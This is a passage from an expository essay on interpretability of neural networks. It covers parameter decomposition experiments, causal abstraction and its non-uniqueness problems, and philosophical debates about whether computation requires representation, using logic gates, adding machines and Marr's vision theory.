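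VPD's advantage over transcoders is clearer in feature splitting. With between half and four times its original capacity, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents every time, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. VPD avoids splitting for the same reason it excludes the lookup table. If it replaced one general subcomponent with several narrow ones, some masks would leave several of them on at once and make the output too large.

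### Attention spread over several heads

An attention layer determines which earlier tokens each position takes information from. At each position, it computes a query and compares it with the key at every earlier position. Each comparison produces a score, and a higher score means more attention. The layer does this separately in each of its heads, and researchers usually study one head at a time.

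VPD splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents that can write to every head. The score in a head $h$ is then a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. Leaving out an adjustment for the distance between the tokens, it is

$$\text{score}_h = \sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c}^\top x)\,(U_{Q,c}^{h\top} U_{K,c'}^{h})\,(V_{K,c'}^\top x')$$

where $x$ is the activation at the current position and $x'$ the one at an earlier position. If a query subcomponent reads 2, a key subcomponent reads 3 and their outputs match with strength 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

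In the second layer of the model, one head puts around 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. A pair of subcomponents that is necessary almost everywhere drives this behaviour in that head and in others. Removing the query half of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Studying only the most obvious head would have revealed just part of the mechanism.

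Another query subcomponent reads linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its activity is high on most of them, but it is usually necessary only after words like "it" or "there", as in "there is". The key subcomponents that match it best respond to those words, so on "she is" it reads the verb but generally finds nothing to match. (The match is crude. A verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.)

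By Sharkey's definition, the feature here is roughly a linking verb after "it" or "there", which is narrower than what the reading direction picks up. We can only know this by looking at what the layer does with the reading. But someone who thinks a state's content depends on what it indicates could say that the activity represents linking verbs in general, and that the network only sometimes uses it.

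### A pronoun and a bracket

To trace computations through the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs with subcomponents as nodes. In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They looked for the subcomponents that matter for this prediction once with the adversarial search and once by switching off all the other subcomponents.

| Treatment of the other subcomponents | Probability of "her", graph of 6 | Probability of "her", graph of 150 |
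|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Masked at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Masked in the most damaging way found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two paths. One detects from "princess" that the subject is female and carries this information to the next position through attention in the last layer. The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the last step of the first path from the full model, its top prediction changed to "his". A similar graph of six subcomponents for "The prince lost" has no clear counterpart for maleness. With only those six, the model predicted "his" even for the princess. The researchers infer that male pronouns may be the default.

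These paths are part of what the model does, but the small graph is misleading as a full account because it omits the subcomponents that suppress other possible predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, since researchers rarely test them against adversarial removals. They don't claim to understand all 150 subcomponents in the larger graph.

The other example is closer to the multi-step computation that Filan wanted. Given "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second layer carries information about the opening bracket to the position of "v". In the third layer, this information helps form a query that matches an opening bracket, and attention then retrieves more detail about the bracket's type. Removing the third layer's relevant output subcomponents lowered the probability of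 ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. So the model still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer reliably identify the right type.

Removing the second layer's output subcomponents lowered the probability to 0.015. But when the researchers removed them from the graph and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed close to 1. It fell again only under adversarial masks. Simply switching parts off can therefore make a necessary step look unnecessary.

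### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent reads one thing and writes another, changing $U$ should change what the model does in the situations that $V$ detects. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They chose a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the opening character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but has little or no activity on other colons. They replaced its writing direction, $U$, with the one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

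They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They measured how strongly each model predicted "o" and how much its other predictions changed. LoRA trained on ten examples changed other predictions less than the manual edit did within 20 tokens of an emoticon, but more across the rest of the text. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

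The manual edit itself needed no training examples, and researchers could predict its main effect from what the subcomponent reads. But they had picked an unusually easy task, in which a few subcomponents deal almost exclusively with emoticons. They also used the first editing technique they tried, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well such edits could work.

### Where the description leaks

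If a description of a network in terms of mechanisms is correct, removing the unnecessary mechanisms won't change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving an optimiser more steps to find damaging removals. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
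| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gave that token a probability of about 44 percent. At 40.22, the probability would be practically zero. Removing some sets of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents therefore destroys the model's predictions, so the description is incomplete by the standard this report applied to sparse autoencoders.

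As with autoencoders, a better decomposition might remove some of these failures, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect it would. But they don't think perfect robustness is possible or even desirable. When a network computes in superposition, its inactive mechanisms each add a little noise, which mostly cancels. Suppose 50 of them each add 0.01 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.01. An adversary could remove the 50 that subtract and leave an error of 0.5. A description that treated all 100 as necessary would be more accurate but much longer.

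They prefer the shorter description, which they call mostly faithful, because nobody is likely to make such a finely tuned removal by accident. This is reasonable, but splitting a network into a few active mechanisms is still a simplification that hides details which sometimes matter. Mechanisms are therefore "leaky abstractions" as much as representations are.

The attribution graphs are incomplete for a different reason. They record only strengths of influence, whereas a computational graph specifies how each step produces the next. One therefore can't calculate the output from an attribution graph without the original model. The strengths of influence are also computed from gradients, which brings back the problem with saturated attention that affected the first version of the method. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained the network's computational graph.

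### Are these still directions in activation space?

The form of the subcomponents supports Shai's objection that the case for parameters would work equally well for activations. Each subcomponent pairs a direction $V$ in the activations entering a matrix with a direction $U$ in the activations leaving it. A transcoder latent also reads one direction and writes another, with a threshold in between. Someone who puts representations first could therefore describe a subcomponent as a link between two features.

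Sharkey replied that he had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave within the old one, but that he considers it different in important ways. The language model results support one of these differences. A transcoder replaces part of the network with its own architecture, and it can keep producing narrower latents as its dictionary grows. In parameter decomposition, the subcomponents must add up to the real weights and work in any combination, so allowing more of them changes little.

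Parameter decomposition and sparse autoencoders can also differ when we transform the hidden activations of the two-layer linear networks by $G$ without changing the output. A subcomponent of the first matrix that wrote $U$ now writes $GU$, and the reading directions in the second matrix change to compensate. Every combination of masks produces the same output as before, so the same subcomponents are necessary for the same inputs. A sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden activations could decompose them differently, because $G$ changes their variances and the angles between them.

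This advantage, however, comes from judging each part by its effect on the output, not from the weights as such, and activation-based methods can judge parts this way too. For example, the directions the Jacobian lens finds would adjust in the same way under a change like $G$. If only the representations a network uses count, as Shai suggested, then parameter decomposition is one way to find them, but the experiments so far don't show that it is the only way.

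## Causal abstraction: identifying an algorithm requires assumptions about representation

Researchers using sparse autoencoders or parameter decomposition split a network into parts and then work out what the parts do. With causal abstraction, they instead propose an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. Anyone who thinks computations are more fundamental than representations needs a test like this. The weights determine every multiplication and addition the network performs, but it takes more work to show that "it adds the first two numbers and then the third" correctly describes those operations.

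The test treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's include its intermediate results. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, for instance by holding the variable at 9. One map, $\tau$, translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and another, $\omega$, translates interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that for every permitted intervention $i$ on the network $L$,

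$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $H$ is the algorithm. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

### Swapping a partial sum

Take an algorithm that adds three numbers by first computing a partial sum, $s = a + b$, and then $y = s + c$. Suppose the network is

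$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = c, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

and the map identifies $h_1$ with $s$. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its state with the value it would have on another input, the source. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), the partial sums are 3 and 9. Replacing 3 with 9 in the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. Replacing $h_1$ in the network also gives 12. The two agree for every other pair of inputs too, so the network passes.

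A rival algorithm first computes $t = b + c$ and then $y = a + t$. Its outputs are the same, so behaviour alone can't rule it out. If the network implemented this algorithm, swapping in the source's value of $t$, which is 12, would give 1 + 12 = 13, but no swap of neurons does that. No map could recover $t$ from the hidden layer, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce identical hidden activations but different values of $b + c$.

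Now add a third hidden neuron, $h_3 = b$, with an outgoing weight of zero. It has no effect on the output, but the hidden layer now determines all three inputs, and we can describe its state with new coordinates:

$$t = h_2 + h_3, \qquad a = h_1 - h_3, \qquad b = h_3$$

For the base input, the activations are 3, 3 and 2. If we set $t$ to 12, keep $a$ and $b$ unchanged, and convert back, the activations become 3, 10 and 2. The output is 13, as the rival algorithm predicts, and the same procedure works for every pair of inputs. A researcher who allows only swaps of whole neurons will accept the first algorithm and reject the second. One who also allows linear mixtures of neurons has to accept both, even though the only change to the network was the addition of a neuron that does nothing.

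Researchers have good reason to allow mixtures of neurons, because trained networks seldom keep one variable per neuron. They usually look for the right mixture with distributed alignment search. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes this method as learning a subspace of the activations such that swapping the part of the state in that subspace produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy. Limiting the search to subspaces relies on the linear representation hypothesis.

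### How an algorithm gives states their content

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate their account with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation (sameness or difference). A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. A network with hand-set weights can implement this algorithm. Its first layer contains two copies of the earlier difference network, one for each pair, so both neurons in a copy output zero only when its two inputs are equal.

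If one pair of inputs stands for facial expressions, those two neurons together represent whether the faces have the same expression. Geiger and colleagues hold that the neurons represent this because of their causal role, which includes both what affects them and what they affect. Content therefore depends on which algorithm the network implements, since we can't tell which parts of the network to treat as variables without knowing the algorithm. This supports the constitutive reading of Sharkey's claim, and to some extent the individuative one. But Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and they don't commit to the stronger view that causal role is all there is to content.

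They also adopt three conditions, which Harding set out in 2023 in a paper on language models, for saying that an internal state represents a property in a given task:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state can get the property wrong.

The neuron $h_1$ in the adding network meets all three conditions. It carries the partial sum, the output depends on it, and the intervention set it to 9 when the partial sum was 3, so the network gave 12 for 1 + 2 + 3. The idle neuron $h_3$ meets only the first condition. Whether something meets the conditions depends on the task. The "Spanish" direction in Anthropic's swapping experiments can meet them for naming a passage's language but apparently not for continuing the passage.

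However, the conditions exclude less than one might expect. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the same-or-different task that compares the first pair but never uses the result, and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Changing the stored comparison therefore does not affect the answer. But a more elaborate intervention can also replace the rule for the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair. With such interventions, the natural algorithm is an abstraction of this circuit too, and on their account the circuit meets all three conditions for representing whether the first pair match. The vehicle is then an operation on the circuit instead of a set of activations. Many people would deny that the circuit works this way, and Geiger and colleagues accept that lax rules about maps may lead to too many representational claims.

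### With an unrestricted map, almost anything fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how large that excess can be. If the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
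3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

The two-neuron adding network fails the second assumption but satisfies it once the idle neuron is added. Real language models probably satisfy it too. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly does, ignoring rounding. The third assumption has weaker theoretical support, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

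Roughly, the theorem holds because a sufficiently complicated map can match activations to any algorithm's variables case by case, like the lookup table that passes a weak test of parameter decomposition. If the activations determine the input, they also determine the value each variable would have. If every output is reachable, some activations will produce whatever answer the algorithm gives after an intervention. Sutter and colleagues regard such matching as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data.

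They therefore tried to find such maps by training. Their first experiments used a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer and a version of the same-or-different task. With linear maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished using the two comparisons by then. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed this apparent evidence about where the network used the comparisons. The most complex maps still reached over 80 percent for networks with random weights. But accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step stayed at around 50 percent with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the activations contained the information but the maps were too small to use it.

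The language model experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted untrained, randomly initialised models of every size with 100 percent accuracy. The two smallest models had not learned the task even after training, but the algorithm still fitted them, though less well.

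The map must account for part of this result. It is a neural network with up to eight layers that converts the activations into new coordinates before the swap and back afterwards, so training can build part of the algorithm into it. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, so it seems to be better evidence about the model. But even the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may have learned some of the task too.

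Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that a network encodes in another way. For example, some small recurrent networks store a sequence of symbols by giving each symbol a direction and each position a different magnitude. But if researchers allow every map, they will find whatever algorithm they look for. To say which algorithm a network implements, they must first assume limits on how it encodes information. This dependence on an assumption about representation is the strongest objection so far to putting computations first.

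### Restricting the map by its predictions

Geiger and colleagues interpret the theorem surprisingly favourably. The proof shows how to control a network through the variables of a chosen algorithm, one at a time, and on many accounts this kind of control is what a causal explanation should provide. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour. But they concede that the interventions may be too complex to carry out.

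Usually we want to know more, such as what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a child succeeds at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If she has learned the general algorithm and can tell "up" from "down", she should also succeed with arrows. Geiger and colleagues argue that an algorithm predicts such cases only if the states that implement it are native to how the system works, so that new inputs will set them correctly. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models behave on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

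One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this criterion. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data. But the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, even in random models. Success on unseen data is therefore not enough by itself, and researchers still have to decide which new inputs a correct map should handle.

Simplicity is another possible restriction. Geiger and colleagues point out that brains and neural networks tend to learn compact solutions, so a simple algorithm with a simple map is more likely to be the right one. Code-breaking is similar. If a key can be as long as the message, some key will turn any encrypted text into any other text of the same length, so finding one doesn't show that it is the right key. But a short key that turns a long encrypted text into sensible prose is almost certainly correct. It is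 hard to decide what counts as simple, though. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older dispute about probes, the classifiers that researchers train to read information from activations. That dispute never produced an agreed way to trade a probe's complexity against its accuracy.

### Linear maps can also mislead

The idle neuron in the adding network showed that a linear map can fit the wrong algorithm. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found the same problem in language models. Suppose a model has one direction that separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are". The model then appears to choose a verb's number from the subject's gender, which no competent model of English does.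 Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever both directions separate the activations clearly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

They found this false rule in the billion-parameter Pythia model. Their other case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the algorithm. To add 27 and 64, a model might compute a variable for carrying the one. Swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates gave maps that controlled the answer well. However, removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random pairs of dimensions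 left it at 99.12 percent on average, so the model's addition seemed to depend very little on the supposed carry variable.

That is strong evidence but not proof, because later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes a similar problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts their song immediately, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also examined where ordinary activations lie. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separates the inputs is at right angles to the one that changes the output. Their result doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model might encode one nonlinearly.

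So a linear encoding is not a sufficient restriction. We also need evidence that the network uses the proposed variable when nobody is intervening.

### One network, several explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked at how often explanations are unique. They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and found more than one in every case. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the causal test on the same network, and a single algorithm could fit different subspaces.

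Later work suggests that this isn't limited to toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of particular groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs, so the choice of intervention matters as well as the choice of map. Joshi and colleagues compare this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. On their view, experiments can only narrow the explanations down to a class that the available interventions can't tell apart.

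Not all of these explanations compete. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a network has no single true decomposition, because descriptions at different levels serve different purposes. This view works well when one explanation is a more detailed version of another, as a Clock circuit may be of the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It is less helpful for the adding network, where "$a + b$ first" and "$b + c$ first" are competing explanations at the same level and predict different results for the same change to a partial sum.

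We can still establish some things about how a network works despite non-uniqueness. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a running total is odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, found using interchange interventions, had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The researchers also established 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, with a controlled rate of error. These claims concern sets of components, such as attention heads, that the researchers specify in advance. This avoids the problem of choosing a map, but only by deciding beforehand which parts of the network can carry information.

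### Is the dependence circular?

Representation and computation seem to depend on each other, because what a state represents depends on the algorithm it helps to implement, and we can't identify that algorithm without assuming something about representation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) contains both ideas. It defines representations as abstractions of circuits, which makes computations more fundamental, and adds that the maps between circuits and representations are not unique.

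The two dependencies concern different things, so they don't form a vicious circle. Testing an algorithm requires an assumption about vehicles, for instance that each variable is a neuron or a direction in activation space, but not about the content of any particular vehicle. In the adding network, we can assume that only single neurons carry variables, find that swapping $h_1$ has the effects of swapping a partial sum, and conclude that $h_1$ represents $a + b$. We didn't assume that conclusion, and the experiment could have refuted it.

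The weights also give some support to the assumption about vehicles. A layer's weight matrix reads directions in the activations, so information along a direction is available to the next step, while information encoded nonlinearly would need further processing first. This helps those who put computations first, because they can judge which vehicles are plausible from the network's individual operations, which need no map. Parameter decomposition offers similar support, since each subcomponent reads one direction. But the weights don't settle whether the assumption is right, because several layers together can use a nonlinear code, and parasite features show that a direction can be readable without playing the proposed role.

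The problem may lie only in our knowledge. A network carries out definite steps whatever maps we allow, so perhaps it implements just one algorithm that we have trouble finding. This is plausible for the adding network, where the rival algorithm relies on a neuron with no effect. But Geiger and colleagues are inclined to treat the abstraction condition as sufficient for implementation when we only want to explain a single, well-defined behaviour. If they are right, a network can implement several rival algorithms at once, and there may be no further fact about which one it uses or what its intermediate states represent. The same indeterminacy arises even in a single logic gate, which has no hidden layer for a complicated map to rearrange.

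## The logic gate with two readings: whether computation needs representation

One kind of electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at a low or a high voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. To say which logical function the gate computes, we must decide which voltage stands for 1 ("true") and which for 0 ("false").

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
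|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, while OR gives 1 when at least one is. Engineers usually let high mean 1, but nothing in the circuit requires this. Swapping the labels changes the function of twelve of the sixteen possible two-input gates. Relabeling also changes what the difference network from the first example computes on zeros and ones, since it outputs "yes" when its inputs differ if 1 means "yes", but when they match if 0 means "yes".

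Intervening on the gate can't show which of the two readings is correct. The rival algorithms for the three-number adding network predicted different results for the same change to a partial sum. Here both readings predict the same voltages after every intervention, because they differ only in how the voltages are labelled. So either there is no fact about which function the gate computes, or that fact depends on something other than the gate's own behaviour.

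### Letting content decide

On the semantic view of computation, what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor summed up this view as "no computation without representation", and Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, describes it as the traditional position in cognitive science.

Mark Sprevak used the gate to defend this view in 2010. According to *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst 2016), Sprevak argued that we can't say whether such a device is an AND gate or an OR gate until we know which voltage represents 1. He had only minimal content in mind. A state must be about something, but Dewhurst notes that this need not involve a thinking agent.

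Oron Shagrir had given a more complex example in 2001. One of his gates distinguishes three levels of voltage. It outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Let high mean 1 and low mean 0. We still have to decide how to classify the middle level:

| Input voltages, in either order | Output voltage | If middle counts as 1 | If middle counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
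| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| middle, middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle, high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes OR if we group its physical states one way and AND if we group them the other way. This ambiguity concerns vehicles as well as contents, because we have to decide which physical states count as the same symbol. Shagrir's full example includes a second gate, and the pair adds two binary digits on one grouping, while both gates compute OR on the other.

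Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that sometimes only one of these readings explains what a system does. Suppose a robot arm has pressure sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface, connected to the two-level gate above. (Shagrir's own gate has the voltages the other way round.) If contact produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, the arm moves only when both sides touch something. If contact produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, it moves when either side touches something. We would explain the first arm's behaviour by saying that the gate computes AND, and the second's by saying that it computes OR. Since the gate is the same in both arms, something outside it must make the difference, and Shagrir proposes that it is what the voltages represent.

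In his 2022 book, *The Nature of Physical Computation*, he extends this to computation in general. He argues that laptops and nervous systems, unlike stomachs and hurricanes, compute because they have certain semantic properties.

### Leaving the labels out

The main rival is the mechanistic view. In *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini (2008) argues that a computational state's functional properties make it the kind of state it is, and that we can specify these properties by explaining how the mechanism works, without mentioning content. He adds in a blog post of the same title that we may still interpret a computation, but the interpretation isn't part of what makes it that computation.

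Coelho Mollo's version defines computing as the manipulation of vehicles by rules that depend only on certain physical differences between them. The mechanism must also have the purpose of doing this, which it can get from a designer or from natural selection. Requiring a purpose excludes most physical systems, which have none. It also allows for mistakes, since an overloaded device may compute a different function from the one it is supposed to.

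Mechanists disagree about the gate. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini accepts that Shagrir's device performs several computations at once and holds that the context determines which of them is most explanatory. Dewhurst himself thinks there is only one computation. He compares the gate with its mirror image, whose output is low only when both inputs are low. Either could serve as an AND gate, but given one low and one high input, the original outputs low and the mirror image outputs high. Dewhurst thinks these voltage patterns are enough to identify the computation, and that whether a gate computes AND or OR is a further question about how we use it.

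Dewhurst acknowledges that this view has drawbacks. It separates computation from logic, so two devices that both serve as AND gates may perform different computations. An adder whose gates distinguish three voltage levels performs a different computation from one whose gates distinguish two. Taken to the extreme, the view implies that no two devices ever perform the same computation, since no two are physically identical. Dewhurst is unsure how best to respond, but suggests either relying on experts to say which physical differences matter or accepting the conclusion. Accepting it would be very awkward for interpretability, because the same trained network would perform different computations on different chips.

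This problem affects Coelho Mollo's definition less. If only the pattern of differences matters, a gate made of water pipes can perform the same computation as one made of silicon. By that standard, the gate and its mirror image seem equivalent in isolation, since each produces one of its two levels only when both inputs have that level. But neither is an AND gate or an OR gate by itself.

Shagrir objects that such theories fail to explain the robot arm. Some mechanists reply that the gate's causal connections to its immediate inputs and outputs determine which function it computes. But Shagrir points out that we can also relabel the states of the whole system, including the sensors. This has led other mechanists to appeal to the environment, which brings them close to the semantic view. Both sides then agree that facts about contact with objects make OR the right description of the second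 arm, but they disagree about whether those facts involve representation.

If the mechanistic view is right, computation can exist without representation. But Sharkey's claim also requires that representation depend on computation, which the mechanistic view does not show.

### The adding machine

Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, argued for the other half, with an adding machine as his example. Addition relates numbers, and numbers aren't physical states. What the machine physically does is turn a series of button presses into a display. Call this mapping $g$, and let $I$ be an interpretation that assigns numbers to presses and displays. The machine adds if there is an interpretation such that

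$$g(x) = y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad +(I(x)) = I(y)$$

For example, pressing the keys for 3 and 5 causes the display for 8. Cummins compares this to London's Tower Bridge. The physical process is the lower span, addition is the upper span, and the interpretation connects them at both ends.

Cummins holds that the display needs nothing more to represent 8. The printed labels don't matter. If someone mislabels the keys and crosses the display's wires, we can still discover what each state represents by finding an interpretation on which the machine adds. Cummins grants that in one sense the machine adds because it represents numbers, but he thinks it is more important that "it represents numbers because it adds".

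Similarly, a programmer may intend a data structure to represent an opponent's hand at bridge. Cummins says that if the program fails, the data structure doesn't represent the hand. Changing only the steps that use the data structure may fix this. If so, whether it represents the hand depends on the computation as well as on the data structure.

However, the adding machine has more than one reading too. Suppose we interpret each number $n$ as $10^n$, so that 3 stands for 1,000 and 5 for 100,000. Pressing 3 and 5 still produces 8, but 8 now stands for 100,000,000, which is 1,000 × 100,000, so the machine multiplies. A slide rule works the same way. Cummins could accept both readings, because he thinks this kind of representation is relative to a target. He says it is a misunderstanding to ask which of two systems a model "really" represents. By the same reasoning, the gate represents truth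 values in two ways and computes both AND and OR.

Algorithms also play a limited role in his account. The condition above concerns only the mapping from presses to displays, so two machines that add by different steps represent the same numbers in their inputs and outputs. If representation results from anything here, it results from the function, and the algorithm matters only for what the intermediate states represent.

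### Content as a gloss

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* starts from the same account of an adder but distinguishes two kinds of content. The adder's states represent numbers, which is their mathematical content. If a shop uses the adder for prices and a warehouse uses it for weights, its states also represent prices in the shop and weights in the warehouse. In theories of the mind, Egan calls such task-specific contents cognitive contents, and she thinks only mathematical content belongs to the computational theory itself.

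Egan's main example is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision, which calculates how light intensity changes across the retinal image. She argues that the same mechanism would compute the same mathematical function in an auditory system, or in a world where light behaved differently. Vision scientists describe it as representing light because this shows how the calculation helps an animal see. Egan calls this description an "intentional gloss".

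Egan also imagines a visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects on Earth. Light behaves differently on Twin Earth, where the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows. A textbook for readers on Earth would say the mechanism represents edges. An edition for both planets might say it represents "edgedows", an invented category that includes edges and shadows. She thinks "edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge", and that the choice depends on what readers want explained.

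If so, the computation doesn't determine the cognitive content, since the mechanisms on the two planets perform the same computation. But Egan's view supports the explanatory reading of Sharkey's claim. She thinks we can explain why the mechanism succeeds from the function, the algorithm and general facts about the environment, and that describing its states as representing edges only makes the explanation easier to follow.

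Against this view, Shagrir argues that if content determines whether the gate computes AND or OR, and content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the facts outside the gate are causal rather than semantic. The gate's internal organisation determines how it responds to each voltage, and the rest of the system determines which voltages it receives. She says that once we have specified how the gate responds to different voltages, nothing remains for content to determine.

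This is convincing about the voltages but raises a problem for the mathematical function. The gate has the same voltage table in both robot arms, although AND and OR are different functions. If the wiring determines which one it computes, the function depends on the gate's surroundings, but Egan said that the function describes a device independently of its environment. If it doesn't, mathematical content looks like a gloss as well. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, would find that conclusion easier to accept. He says that calling voltages 1s and 0s helps engineers project the structure of a logical model onto a circuit, which is useful whether or not the circuit really represents anything.

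Egan still holds that content is pragmatic. According to Orlandi's *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), Egan's 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, presents an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. In *Symposium*, a discussion of the book, Egan says that the same mental states might have had different contents if the practical reasons for assigning those contents had been different. But in a comment under Kirchhoff’s *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, she insists that the vehicles must be real, because otherwise nothing would explain the capacity in question.

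### Building a theory of content on computation

Coelho Mollo hopes to explain content without treating it as a gloss. He adopts Marcin Miłkowski's slogan "there is no representation without computation", which reverses Fodor's, and argues that theories of representation should start from the mechanistic view.

He thinks existing theories face a dilemma. Some appeal to biological purpose, but this often leaves content indeterminate. A toad snaps its tongue at small dark moving spots, which in its habitat are usually edible insects. Natural selection favoured this response, but that doesn't settle whether the toad's brain state represents an insect, food or a dark moving spot. Other theories appeal to a shared structure, like that between a map and a city. These are too permissive, because any structure resembles many things.

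If we start from computation, only states that play a part in a computing mechanism could represent. This would exclude blood vessels in the brain, even though the brain depends on them. How a state interacts with other states, the senses and the muscles would also rule out some of the contents it might have. Coelho Mollo admits that these restrictions aren't enough to determine content, so his proposal only partly supports the individuative reading.

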